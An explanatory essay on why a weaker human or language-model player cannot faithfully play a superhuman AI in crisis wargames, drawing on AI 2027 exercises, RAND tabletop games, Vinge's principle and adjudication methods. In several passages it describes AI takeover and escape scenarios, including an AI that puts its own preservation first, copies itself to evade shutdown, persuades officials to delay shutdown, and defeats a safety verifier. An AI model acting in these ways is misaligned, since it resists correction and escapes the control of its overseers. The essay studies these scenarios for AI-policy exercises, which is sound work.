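# Why a weaker player cannot reproduce a smarter adversary's strategy in games

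## Who plays the superhuman AI in a crisis game

A crisis game is a wargame or tabletop exercise in which people or programs play the parties to a crisis. Research groups now run crisis games about very capable AI. In these games, a company builds a system that outperforms people, and the players work out what the company, its rivals and governments do next. In some of them, a player also takes the role of the AI. That player is less capable than the AI being played, and it is unclear how much this spoils the game.

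The AI researcher Steven Adler once played the AI in a crisis game with about a dozen people. Other players took the roles of the US President and the President's Chief of Staff, and a single player represented the whole AI safety community. The game followed the pace of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until superhuman systems arrive at the end of 2027. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. Adler's character grew more capable with every round, including at training still stronger AI.

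The person playing the AI first rolled dice to decide its values, which took no intelligence. The result was an AI that was not evil but would put its own preservation ahead of the good of humanity. He then had to make plans for it, and he knew he was the wrong person to do so. He wrote that his plans were "probably all worse" than those of a real superintelligence.

Rolling dice is a sensible way to choose the AI's values, because nobody knows which values a powerful AI would end up with and organisers can list some possibilities. The method doesn't work for the AI's plans, because organisers can only list plans that someone has already thought of.

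The stand-in is the person or language model that plays the superhuman AI, in this case Adler. The target system is the stronger AI that the stand-in represents, which often does not exist yet.

In the AI Futures exercise, the gap in ability between the AI and the person playing it grows during the game. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the game opens in April 2027 of the scenario, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The team chose that date because the scenario feels to them anywhere close to a robust prediction only up to that point. Most games end with the development of superintelligence, so the player usually starts out playing a superhuman coder and finishes playing an AI smarter than any human. The gap is widest in the last rounds, when the players learn how the scenario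 ends.

### Roles, turns and rulings

The exercise takes four hours and works for eight to 14 people. The team has run it more than 30 times, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Each player gets a role with its own goals, and a facilitator guides the group through the rounds.

A crisis game differs from a discussion because decisions have consequences inside it. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) borrows wargaming analyst Peter Perla's definition of a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare, without real forces, in which the players' decisions shape the events and the events shape the next decisions. In each turn, players therefore learn the situation, decide what to do, find out what their actions achieved, and face the new situation.

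The third step is the hard one. In chess, the rules fix what a move does. *Shall We Play a Game*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, describes more open-ended wargames in which players state their moves in ordinary language and adjudicators propose the outcomes. An adjudicator is the person or program that decides what each player's action achieves. The facilitator often does this job too, according to *Adjudication*, a background text from opanalytics.ca for a 2020 wargaming course in Canberra. If the stand-in announces that the AI will talk a minister out of a shutdown, the adjudicator has to rule on whether the minister gives in.

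There are several ways to rule. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, sets out the traditional ones:

- Under rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result.
- Under semi-rigid adjudication, the rules give a result that the adjudicator may change.
- Under free adjudication, the adjudicator relies on professional judgement.

The Prussian wargame Kriegsspiel was rigid in the 1820s and relied on tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to judgement because the rules were too slow for real operations. A game about superhuman AI can hardly be entirely rigid, because no one has the data to write the tables.

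An adjudicator's ruling can change the course of a game. Suppose a player proposes an action and the adjudicator decides that it succeeds on a roll of 7 or higher with a 20-sided die, a 70 per cent chance. A more sceptical adjudicator might require 15 or higher, a 30 per cent chance. If the player rolls a 10, the action succeeds under the first ruling but fails under the second.

Epstein measured how often this happens when AI systems do the judging. The test reused 378 player actions from nine scripted games and held the die rolls fixed, so that only the rulings could alter an outcome. When an AI judge ruled on the same actions a second time, it changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes if it started from the rulebook's number and adjusted it, and 14 to 16 per cent if it set the number without that starting point. Epstein measured only consistency and did not try to establish which rulings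 were correct, and it is hard to see how anyone could for most events in a game of this kind.

Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that adjudicators are in effect the dominant players, not impartial controllers. He also found the usual methods unreliable for novel problems with little experience or data behind them, such as a regional nuclear conflict. A superhuman AI is a more novel problem than that. A strong move by the AI can be lost in two ways: the person playing the AI may not think of it, or the adjudicator, who is not superintelligent either, may not believe it would work.

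### What organisers want from the game

Some organisers want forecasts. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write *AI 2027*, with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. The team calls predicting how superhuman AI in 2027 would go an "impossible task", similar to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go but even further from past cases. They think it is still worth attempting, for the same reason that the US military games out a war over Taiwan. They say that working through a whole scenario brings up questions and connections they had missed, and can change how likely a possibility seems. It also puts concrete predictions on record, which others can check years later.

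That defence is modest and reasonable. It requires the stand-in to play only well enough to raise questions the organisers would otherwise have missed, not to play like a superintelligence. But it does not justify treating the endings themselves as evidence, say by counting how often humanity comes out well, because the endings depend on how well the stand-in plays the AI.

Other organisers run games for practice. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* recommends wargames because people can experiment and learn from experience in a "safe-to-fail" environment. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge describes *Intelligence Rising* as a game with a similar aim, in which decision-makers stress-test their assumptions about how AI will develop. A mediocre opponent does less harm when the aim is practice. An official who has never had to decide within half an hour whether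 to shut down a data centre learns something from doing it once, even if a policy researcher is playing the AI. But the game may give the official a false sense of how much time and warning a real crisis would allow.

A third use is to find gaps in a government's preparations. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND, a US research organisation. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, they faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second, set one week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and had spread through digital systems worldwide. Notetakers recorded which questions the players needed answered, which capabilities they wished they had, and which plans should be written in advance. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises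 in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers a later, similar series, in which a recurring problem was deciding when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis.

A crisis game can reveal real gaps even when the AI is played weakly. If a game shows that nobody has the authority to disconnect a network, that finding holds however clumsy the move that exposed it. But the attack may not have been good enough to find a gap, so finding none doesn't show that none exist.

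Nobody plays the AI in the RAND exercise; the researchers wrote its actions into the scenario beforehand. This does not solve the problem, because the researchers are human too and had to imagine what the agents would do. A scripted AI also cannot respond to what the players try. But the organisers do not have to improvise a superintelligence, and this seems a reasonable compromise, since they are interested in what officials need.

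### Why the stand-in is a person or a current model

Organisers use a weaker player because they have no alternative. The target system may not exist, or its developer may not let outsiders use it. Smith and colleagues argue for running games about artificial general intelligence anyway. Such a system, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task, was hypothetical when they wrote, and experts did not agree on how to define it. They expected US policy to develop mostly through crises and incidents, so the work that can be done early is contingency planning, and waiting for the real system to provide a realistic opponent would make that planning too late.

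Language models are the other candidates for the role. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a program that automates games in which players are not restricted to a menu of moves. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes work by the CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel in which language models serve as allies, adversaries and evaluators. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports on a game in which an AI played a hostile state. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project looks for a developer to build an online version of its game, with language models playing the other characters so that no facilitator is needed. The team hopes that millions of people will eventually play it.

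A language model is cheap to run and can play the same game a thousand times without tiring. Because it is a related kind of machine, it may also resemble the target system in ways that a person does not. But these advantages don't make it as strong as the target system. A model available today that plays the role of an AI from a year or two in the future is weaker than the system it portrays, as Adler was, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

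### How to put a number on the gap

"Weaker" is a vague word, and chess has a precise version of it. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength from which one can compute the expected score between two players, where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older text of the international chess federation, has a formula that closely approximates the official tables:

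P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player's expected score per game is P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is that player's rating minus the opponent's. P is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, about 0.91 when the player is rated 400 points higher, and 0.99 when the gap is 800 points. Over a hundred games with a 400-point gap, the stronger player should score about 91 points, which could mean 91 wins and nine losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

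The rating scale is arbitrary, as FIDE (2023) notes in its rating regulations, so only the differences between players' ratings matter. The formula is also an idealisation. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, an older analysis of real results, found 836 games in which the gap was exactly 400 points. The stronger side scored 88.2 per cent, a little under the prediction.

A rating gap summarises who wins and how often, but not how they win. Two chess players can be 400 points apart and still agree on most moves, with the whole difference coming from a few positions where one sees something the other does not. Whoever plays the AI in a crisis game has to produce its actual moves, because the players on the human side respond to what it does. There is also no rating to start from, since no one has a record of thousands of decided contests between governments and AI systems from which to calculate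 one, and the adjudicator's rulings determine who wins a crisis game.

A weaker player standing in for a superhuman AI may make the AI look less dangerous than it would be. The theoretical basis for this worry is Vinge's principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, which holds that a less intelligent agent cannot predict a more intelligent agent's exact moves where perfect play is out of reach. The stand-in would then miss the moves that people most needed to see.

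A game can also make the AI too strong. In the RAND scenario, AI agents spread worldwide without any player having a chance to prevent it. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts another game based on *AI 2027*, in which the players unplugged the servers but still largely agreed afterwards that the surviving AI would win, possibly by a method they would never have thought of. They may have been right, but nobody had to work out the AI's winning moves, and an adjudicator who reasons this way can make any AI unbeatable.

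What does a crisis game miss when the player standing in for the AI is weaker than the AI itself, and does this always make the AI look less dangerous than it is?

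## The logical argument: predicting every move would mean playing as well

### From a rejection letter to a principle

The idea that nobody can fully portray a character smarter than themselves comes from science fiction. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalls that in 1962, during his last year of high school, he wanted to write about the first person with a direct link between mind and computer. His younger sister found the plot dull, except for the chimpanzee on which the scientists would try the link first. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story and saved the human for a sequel.

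John W. Campbell bought the story, "Bookworm, Run!", for the magazine *Analog*. The chimpanzee accidentally gains access to all the US government's files, escapes from the most secure site in the country and deduces that there is a spy network the authorities had missed. A general then opposes giving the link to a person, because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we".

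Vinge later tried writing the kind of story he had been saving up. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise, or after they have become senile.

In *If we can't imagine human superintelligence, can we describe it in fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025), James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's verdict silly. Campbell had already published other stories about superhuman minds, and Harris thinks a writer can portray such a mind through what it perceives and does. He finds it easy to imagine, for example, the janitor in *Flowers for Algernon* who becomes a genius after an operation, learns new languages and excels academically. Harris has a point about novels, because a novelist can report that a character has solved a problem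 without being able to solve it. The stand-in in a crisis game has a harder job, because they must choose specific moves for the other players to respond to.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky generalized Vinge's advice into Vinge's law: "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." The reason, according to the *Vinge's Law* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, is that an author would have to be just as smart as such a character to know how it would really think.

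Vinge's principle is the same claim about real agents. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers wanted a machine that played better than they did, so they had to accept that they could not predict its moves without a computer's help.

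### The argument in steps

The argument concerns a player's policy, the rule for what that player does in every situation the game can reach. Here, S is the stronger player and W is the weaker player.

1. S is stronger than W. With the same time and tools, S gets better results against the same opponents.
2. Suppose that W can name S's move in every position, within the time allowed for a move.
3. W can then make S's move in every position.
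4. A player who always makes S's moves gets S's results.
5. W is therefore at least as strong as S, which contradicts step 1.
6. So the supposition in step 2 is false, and there is at least one position in which W cannot name S's move in time.

This conclusion is weaker than it may look. W must fail somewhere, but the argument doesn't reveal where, how often or how badly.

The smarter player might also choose at random between several moves, as a good poker player does. Neither player can then name the move in advance, but the argument still works if the weaker player has to know the probability of each move instead. A weaker player who knew these probabilities in every position could choose moves at random with the same probabilities and get the smarter player's results on average.

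### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents a shorter version of the argument as a formal proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction, and nearly every line depends on a condition that he leaves out.

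He begins by supposing that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Given his definition, this has to mean all of them, so predicting most of them correctly would not refute him.

He infers that this person can make the same decisions. That follows only if the person has the same information as the system and finishes each prediction before the decision is due. For example, a prediction that takes a year doesn't help someone who has to act within a minute.

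The next inference is that a person who makes the same decisions as the superintelligence is as smart as it is. This is reasonable if being smart means making good decisions, and if the person reached those decisions without help. Someone who copies the machine's answers is no smarter than before. The range of decisions also matters, because matching a superintelligence at tic-tac-toe doesn't show that a person can match it at anything else.

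Yampolskiy then reaches a contradiction, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. This step is sound if "smart" covers the same tasks as in the previous step. It follows that no person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, but a person might still predict some of them, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than chance. In a chess position with 20 legal moves, as *Vingean uncertainty* points out, even someone who knows no chess is well calibrated if they give each move a 5 per cent chance, and a person who knows some chess can narrow the options further.

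Adding the missing conditions makes the proof valid, but it also makes it the same as the six-step argument, with the same limits. Calling it an "impossibility result" overstates its strength.

### When perfect play is possible

The argument holds only when the domain is rich, both players have equal time and tools, and the prediction covers the stronger player's whole policy. If any of these conditions is not met, a weaker agent can sometimes predict or match a stronger one.

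*Rich domain* defines richness relative to our own intelligence. A domain is rich if its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for us to find all the best ones, and if its known rules do not let us easily prove that some goal is out of reach. Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* explains that every position in the game has one or more best moves, which nobody can improve on. Most adults who have played a few games know how to play perfectly. A superintelligence has no better strategy to find, so it is not the stronger player, and step 1 of the argument fails. A person may still guess its exact move wrongly where several moves are equally good, but the mistake does not affect the result.

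This example works only if the players can do nothing but make legal moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* imagines a tic-tac-toe machine that turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander 20,000 dollars to punch its opponent. *Real is rich* makes the same point about chess, where a player at a real board could, for example, bribe the referees, drug the opponent or switch pieces when the opponent isn't looking.

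Crisis games are about the real world, where all such options exist. AISafety.info gives geopolitics as an example of a rich domain and says that any domain where people keep discovering better strategies must be rich. Cyberattacks easily pass this test, and persuasion and military planning probably do too.

A complicated domain can still leave little room for skill. In chaotic systems, a small uncertainty at the start makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence, and AI Impacts concludes that the skill ceiling for those predictions is low. If an AI's plan depends on exactly how a panicking crowd will move, the AI may have to guess like everyone else. A real crisis includes some problems where skill matters a lot and others where it matters little, so a human stand-in might be far worse than the target system at finding software flaws but only slightly worse at predicting a riot.

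### Running the program by hand

In a comment under the Arbital entry on Vinge's principle, a reader raises the good objection that a person with pen and paper could carry out every step of Deep Blue's program and so predict its moves exactly. The reader admits that this would take too long to be feasible, but wonders whether the machine is then more intelligent or only faster.

The objection is correct, but it shows only that playing strength is relative to time. If a program examines 100 million positions a second and a person examines one, the person needs more than three years to reproduce a single second of the program's work, and would lose a chess match on time. Without a clock, anyone with unlimited patience and paper could in principle search chess to the end and play it perfectly, so it would make no sense to call one player stronger than another. Similarly, an official in a crisis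 who needs three years to work out an AI's next step has not predicted it in any useful sense.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that classical Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Such an agent could work out the best policy in advance, so a smarter successor could not surprise it. Vinge's principle therefore applies only to agents with limited computing power, which includes all real agents.

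A predictor might also find a shortcut that avoids most of the work. In an essay on predicting AI systems, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that thinking allows such a shortcut. They accept that someone who knew a person's brain in enough detail could in principle predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but they expect the prediction to take much more computing than the choice itself. They argue that this is plausible and admit that they cannot derive it from first principles.

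Vinge's principle doesn't depend on whether they are right. If a shortcut existed and W could use it in time, W could make S's moves and would not be the weaker player.

The remaining option is to run the program on a fast computer. A person who has the target system can use it to generate every move and play those moves. But then the target system is playing, so organisers who could do this would not need a stand-in.

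In crisis games, the person playing an AI rarely has as much time as the AI would. Steven Adler had half an hour to plan several months of an AI's activity, while the AI would have had the full months. A scenario writer, by contrast, can spend weeks on an attack that an AI would devise in seconds. The science fiction writer Larry Niven noticed that authors can likewise take months over a puzzle that a character solves in seconds, though Arbital reports that he still found superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write. Extra time can make up for slow thinking, but it may not help a stand-in who would never have the idea.

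### Guessing single moves

Weak players often predict strong ones correctly. If a chess player is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can name it. In a crisis game, someone playing the part of an AI facing shutdown may well be right to guess that it would try to copy itself to another server. These cases are consistent with the argument, which rules out only correct prediction in every position.

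We therefore cannot conclude from this argument that any particular game went wrong. A four-hour game with half-hour rounds has at most eight turns, and a stand-in could in principle get all eight right by luck. Nobody would know whether it had without the target system to compare with.

Moves in a crisis game are also much less detailed than moves in chess. A stand-in might announce that the AI persuades a minister to delay a shutdown. Thinking of that move is easy, but finding the words that would persuade this minister is hard, and the game usually skips that step. So a stand-in can name the right kind of action and still miss most of what would make the target system dangerous. The adjudicator then has to decide how well the AI would have carried out the action.

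Telling the stand-in to play a smarter AI doesn't solve this. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says he is too weak a chess player to distinguish Kasparov's level from that of a lesser grandmaster. If he had to guess either player's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so he would name the same move for both. The stand-in is in the same position when a facilitator announces that the AI has advanced from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The stand-in may assume that the AI has more resources or better tools, but still has to choose between plans that a person can think of.

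### Strange moves are not evidence of strength

An agent can also be unpredictable without being smarter than the person predicting it. Arbital notes that a program might surprise people by searching a part of the possibilities that they handle badly, while being less competent than they are overall. When a language model plays the AI, moves that no human player would have considered may just be bad, so they do not by themselves show that the game has come closer to simulating a superintelligence.

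Some mathematical results about unpredictability don't depend on a gap in intelligence. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that for any algorithm that labels agents safe or unsafe, there is an agent that it always gets wrong. This agent runs the algorithm on its own description and does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, making a dangerous request if the label is "safe" and only a harmless one if the label is "unsafe". The agent doesn't have to be clever, only able to run the algorithm, and even a much more sophisticated algorithm would have an agent like this.

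Such proofs show that no single method can predict every possible agent, but they leave open whether someone can predict a particular one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this objection to an earlier proof based on the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. By the same reasoning, no general method can decide whether a program will behave like a calculator, but engineers still build reliable calculators. Vinge's principle is about the narrower case of one weaker player trying to predict one stronger player.

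A predictor can also fail because it lacks information. Suppose an AI learns that part of its environment has changed, but not exactly how. In the worst case, it could interpret the change in any way, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that its choices then can't be predicted from its past behaviour. A smarter observer with the same information would do no better. This is a serious problem for crisis games, which are about what an AI does when its circumstances change, but it is separate from the stand-in's weakness.

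### Same moves, same strength, same effect

Organisers might want a stand-in to make the same moves as the target system, to make different moves that are just as strong, or only to have the same effect on the other players.

The six steps establish that, in a rich domain, a weaker player standing in for a smarter adversary cannot reliably produce the adversary's moves with equal time and tools.

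A stand-in could in principle play as well as the target system without copying its moves, just as two chess players with the same rating may have quite different styles. But a stand-in that is weaker than the target system under equal conditions cannot match its strength, whatever moves it chooses. This follows from the definition of "weaker" and does not depend on the argument about prediction.

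Neither point gives the size of the shortfall. Even when the difference in results is known, logic alone sets only a low minimum for how often the moves must differ. Take two chess players 400 Elo points apart. The weaker one should score about 0.09 points per game against the stronger, while an exact copy of the stronger player would average 0.5 if the two alternated colors. The weaker player therefore scores about 0.41 points less per game than the copy would. Their results are the same when they make the same moves, so the whole difference must come from games with at least one different move. Each such game can account for at most one point, so the weaker player must choose a different move in at least about 41 games out of 100.

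One such move in each of those games would be enough. If every game lasts 40 moves, the two players differ on 41 moves out of 4,000, or about 1 per cent. That figure is a minimum rather than an estimate, because the players might disagree on half of their moves and the argument would still hold.

Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. His proof doesn't support this, because a much stronger player can depart from an opponent's predictions on very few moves, while a weaker player can surprise an opponent all the time.

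The argument does not directly bear on whether a stand-in can have the same effect on the other players. If organisers want to find out whether officials can agree on who may disconnect a network, the officials need a believable attack that has already got past the defences. Who devised it matters little to them. RAND's scripted attacks served this purpose, and scripting the AI is close to Vinge's advice to keep the superhuman character offstage. An adjudicator can also rule that the stand-in's plan succeeds, much as an author can declare that a clever-sounding idea works.

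A ruling like that may give a mediocre plan the success that the target system would have achieved with a better one, in which case the officials face roughly the right situation. It may also give the AI a success that no real system could have had, in which case the game overstates the threat.

The adjudicator could also make the opposite mistake and reject the target system's best move, even if the stand-in somehow found it. Arbital gives the example of showing people in the 11th century a sketch of an air conditioner. They wouldn't recognise it as a good way to cool a house, because they lacked the physics to see why it works. A real air conditioner would cool the house regardless of what they thought, but a move in the game succeeds only if the adjudicator accepts it. Even a real superintelligence playing its own part might therefore do badly.

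The same effect is often good enough for practising decisions under pressure. But if the organisers want to learn which defences would hold, they need the attacks the target system would try, or attacks at least as strong, and a weaker stand-in with equal resources cannot be relied on to supply them.

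## Why the winner can be predictable when the moves are not

A person can often predict who will win a contest even when they can't predict any of the moves. This suggests that organisers of a crisis game could get around the stand-in's weakness by deciding what the AI achieves without specifying how.

### What a novice knows about Kasparov

In the same essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a belief about how the game will end. He expects Kasparov to win rather than draw or lose, and the better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on that win. The forecast is vague, because a huge number of final positions count as wins, but it can still turn out to be false.

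Yudkowsky can predict that Kasparov will win because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do and believes he can do it. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took a different route. He only has to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads.

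One reader of the essay objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, even though gravity is not intelligent. Another replied that knowing the probability of every bounce is enough to predict that the ball ends up in the hole, but knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict that he wins, because one also has to know that he is trying to win.

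A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. If it is set to 20 degrees, anyone can predict the room's temperature, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat reaches the same temperature by different actions because it responds to whatever happens. This explains most of why Kasparov's win can be predictable when his moves are not. It also means that a player who can correct course doesn't need to foresee everything.

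### RandomBlue

*Vingean uncertainty* contains a thought experiment that separates forecasts of moves from forecasts of results. An observer plays chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, assigns a probability to every legal move. These probabilities are well calibrated, meaning Deep Blue plays about one in five of the moves given a 20 per cent chance. A second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random according to the observer's probabilities.

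In any position, the observer makes the same forecast of the next move for both players, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

This would be a contradiction for an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could multiply the probabilities of the moves in every possible game, then add up the results for the games that end in a win. The sum would be a player's chance of winning, and it would be the same for both players. Nobody can do this calculation for chess, so the observer's belief that Deep Blue will win comes instead from knowing how strong it is.

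Suppose that five moves look equally good to the observer, but only one of them wins. The observer gives each a probability of 20 per cent, which is well calibrated because Deep Blue will play exactly one of the five. These probabilities reflect the observer's ignorance of which move wins. Deep Blue can identify the winning move and plays it every time, while RandomBlue picks at random using the observer's probabilities and so plays it only one time in five.

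The same difference explains why a surprising move is a bad sign for the observer when Deep Blue plays it and a good sign when RandomBlue does. Deep Blue plays only the move it rates highest. If the observer gave that move a 2 per cent chance, Deep Blue has probably found an advantage in it that the observer missed, so the observer should expect the rest of the game to go worse. When RandomBlue plays the same move, it has picked at random a move that the observer had good reason to think was poor, so the observer should now expect to win sooner.

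An opponent's surprising move is a bad sign only if the opponent is strong. People could explain early chess programs' moves by the programs' quirks, such as moving the queen too often. According to a text from the Future of Life Institute, this stopped working as the programs improved. A human master's prediction of a modern program's move should now match the master's prediction of which move leads to a win.

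### Playing the guesses in a crisis game

A stand-in does the same thing as RandomBlue if they guess at every turn what a superhuman AI would probably do and then play one of the likely answers. Even if the guesses are as good as anyone could make them, the stand-in will play much worse than the AI. Rolling dice for the AI's plans, as Adler did for its values, would therefore fail even if the organisers had listed the AI's best plan, because the dice would rarely choose it.

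Consider a crisis with three decisive moments, at each of which the AI needs one particular move to succeed. The target system finds all three moves. Experts would guess each of them with probability 0.2, and the stand-in draws from the experts' guesses. If the draws are independent, the stand-in finds all three with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or in 0.8 per cent of games. In 51.2 per cent of games it finds none of them. An AI that would always succeed in reality therefore succeeds in about eight games out of 1,000. If organisers ran the game 30 times, there would be only about a 21 per cent chance that even one of those games included all three moves.

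The 0.2 is made up, but the chance of finding all three moves falls quickly for other values too. A stand-in that finds each move half the time finds all three in 12.5 per cent of games, and one that finds each move 90 per cent of the time finds all three in 73 per cent.

The example exaggerates the problem by assuming that the three draws are independent and that only one move works at each moment. If the moves all belong to a single plan, a stand-in who thinks of the plan may find all of them, and the 0.8 per cent could rise to as much as 20 per cent. In a real crisis, several moves may work at each moment, and a stand-in needs to find only one.

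A sensible person would also play whatever looked best to them instead of a random move, and so avoid the obvious blunders that RandomBlue sometimes makes. This helps little at the decisive moments, though, if the right move looks no better to them than four others.

Human players can also learn the wrong lesson from surprising moves. When a weak stand-in plays the AI, a strange move is often a mistake, and officials can usually ignore it safely. A strange move by a real superhuman AI would be a reason to worry, but officials who have played many games against stand-ins could have learned to relax when they see one.

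### Granting the AI a result

An adjudicator can avoid the problem by ruling on results instead of moves, so that nobody has to find the words that would persuade the minister. The ruling then depends only on the stronger player's result, which people may be able to predict even though they can't predict the moves.

The disadvantage is that the result now depends on what the adjudicator already believed. If Kasparov's match against the lesser grandmaster were run this way, an organiser who thought Kasparov wins 90 per cent of such games would roll a ten-sided die and record a win for him unless it landed on 10. After 1,000 rolls, the organiser would have recorded about 900 wins for Kasparov and learned nothing about either player.

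A crisis game has the same problem. If the adjudicator gives the AI a 70 per cent chance of escaping a shutdown, it will escape in about 70 per cent of games. Someone who cites those games as evidence that shutdowns fail is citing the adjudicator's opinion. Playing more games makes the figure more precise but doesn't test whether the adjudicator's estimate was right.

Granting the AI a result also removes part of what makes the exercise a wargame in the sense Rubel takes from Perla. If the AI escapes regardless of what the officials do, the game can't show whether a better defence would have stopped it. The adjudicator could lower the AI's chances when the officials prepare well, but would then have to guess how much their preparation helps.

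The game can still test what the officials do after the AI escapes. Organisers could run it twice, once with the AI escaping and once with the escape failing, and compare how the officials respond. They would not need to know how likely an escape is.

It would also help to record every result the adjudicator grants, with its probability and the reason for it. Downes-Martin blames unreliable wargames partly on designs that treat the players' decisions as the main output. When the adjudicator decides what the AI achieves, the adjudicator's decisions are at least as important to record.

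### Why a crisis is harder to call than a chess game

It would be fairly safe to predict that a superhuman AI would beat a government if people could be as confident in the AI as they are in Kasparov. But their confidence in Kasparov comes partly from his record of beating a great many strong players, which makes it reasonable to expect that he will beat another. Superhuman AI has no such record against governments.

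Chess also starts with equal forces. Even Kasparov would probably lose to another grandmaster if he started without his queen. In a crisis, the AI may be far more intelligent than the officials but control few machines and little money, while the officials control the power supply. The adjudicator has to weigh these advantages against each other and can't decide the winner from intelligence alone.

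In chess, everyone also knows the goal and the rules. Yampolskiy notes that in most real-world cases, people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in abstract terms such as "make the world better". People who don't know the goal will struggle to say what would count as a win for the AI. Its goal may be to take over a government, or only to keep running until it has finished some task.

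People can still make some predictions without knowing the goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could tell that the machine moves energy efficiently without knowing what the energy is for. Similarly, an adjudicator might expect almost any capable AI to seek computers, electricity and protection from being switched off. The adjudicator can reasonably use this to guess what the AI will try to get, but not to decide whether it succeeds.

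### Chaos and the limits of prediction

In a chaotic system, such as a panicking crowd, small uncertainties grow exponentially, which limits even a superintelligence's predictions. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as the classic example. More than about ten days ahead, detailed simulations of the atmosphere are less accurate than historical averages for the same place.

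Better measurements extend predictions only slightly. In pinball, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision. Measuring the ball's starting position 1,000 times more precisely therefore makes only about four more collisions predictable, because 5⁴ is 625. Measuring it a million times more precisely adds between eight and nine.

Heninger and Johnson think that some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for the same reason, which would make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a familiar kind of story. An AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons that kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because some step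 would depend on something chaotic.

I find this convincing about the story but much less so about persuasion in general, because a good salesperson doesn't need to predict a customer's exact thoughts. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, and AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is clearly predictable.

One reply is that an AI can steer events as well as predict them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically when left alone but stays upright if something vibrates it fast enough. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that expert pinball players keep the ball away from the more chaotic parts of the table. They don't have to predict 20 bounces if they can hit the ball again after two.

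People carry out long plans in a chaotic world, so chaos can't make planning impossible. Showing that an AI would plan no better than people would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth using, which is hard to believe while science is still making progress.

AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion about an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who claim that intelligence matters less for long-term goals and that people aided by narrow AI could therefore compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks the advantage of greater intelligence may be smaller than expected, but doubts it is close to zero.

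An adjudicator should look mainly at whether the AI can correct its plan along the way. A plan that needs 15 people to react in exactly the right way, with no chance to adjust, should almost always fail. Chaos is a much weaker reason to rule against a plan if the AI can watch each reaction and try something else.

### What Bostrom and Nielsen thought people could still predict

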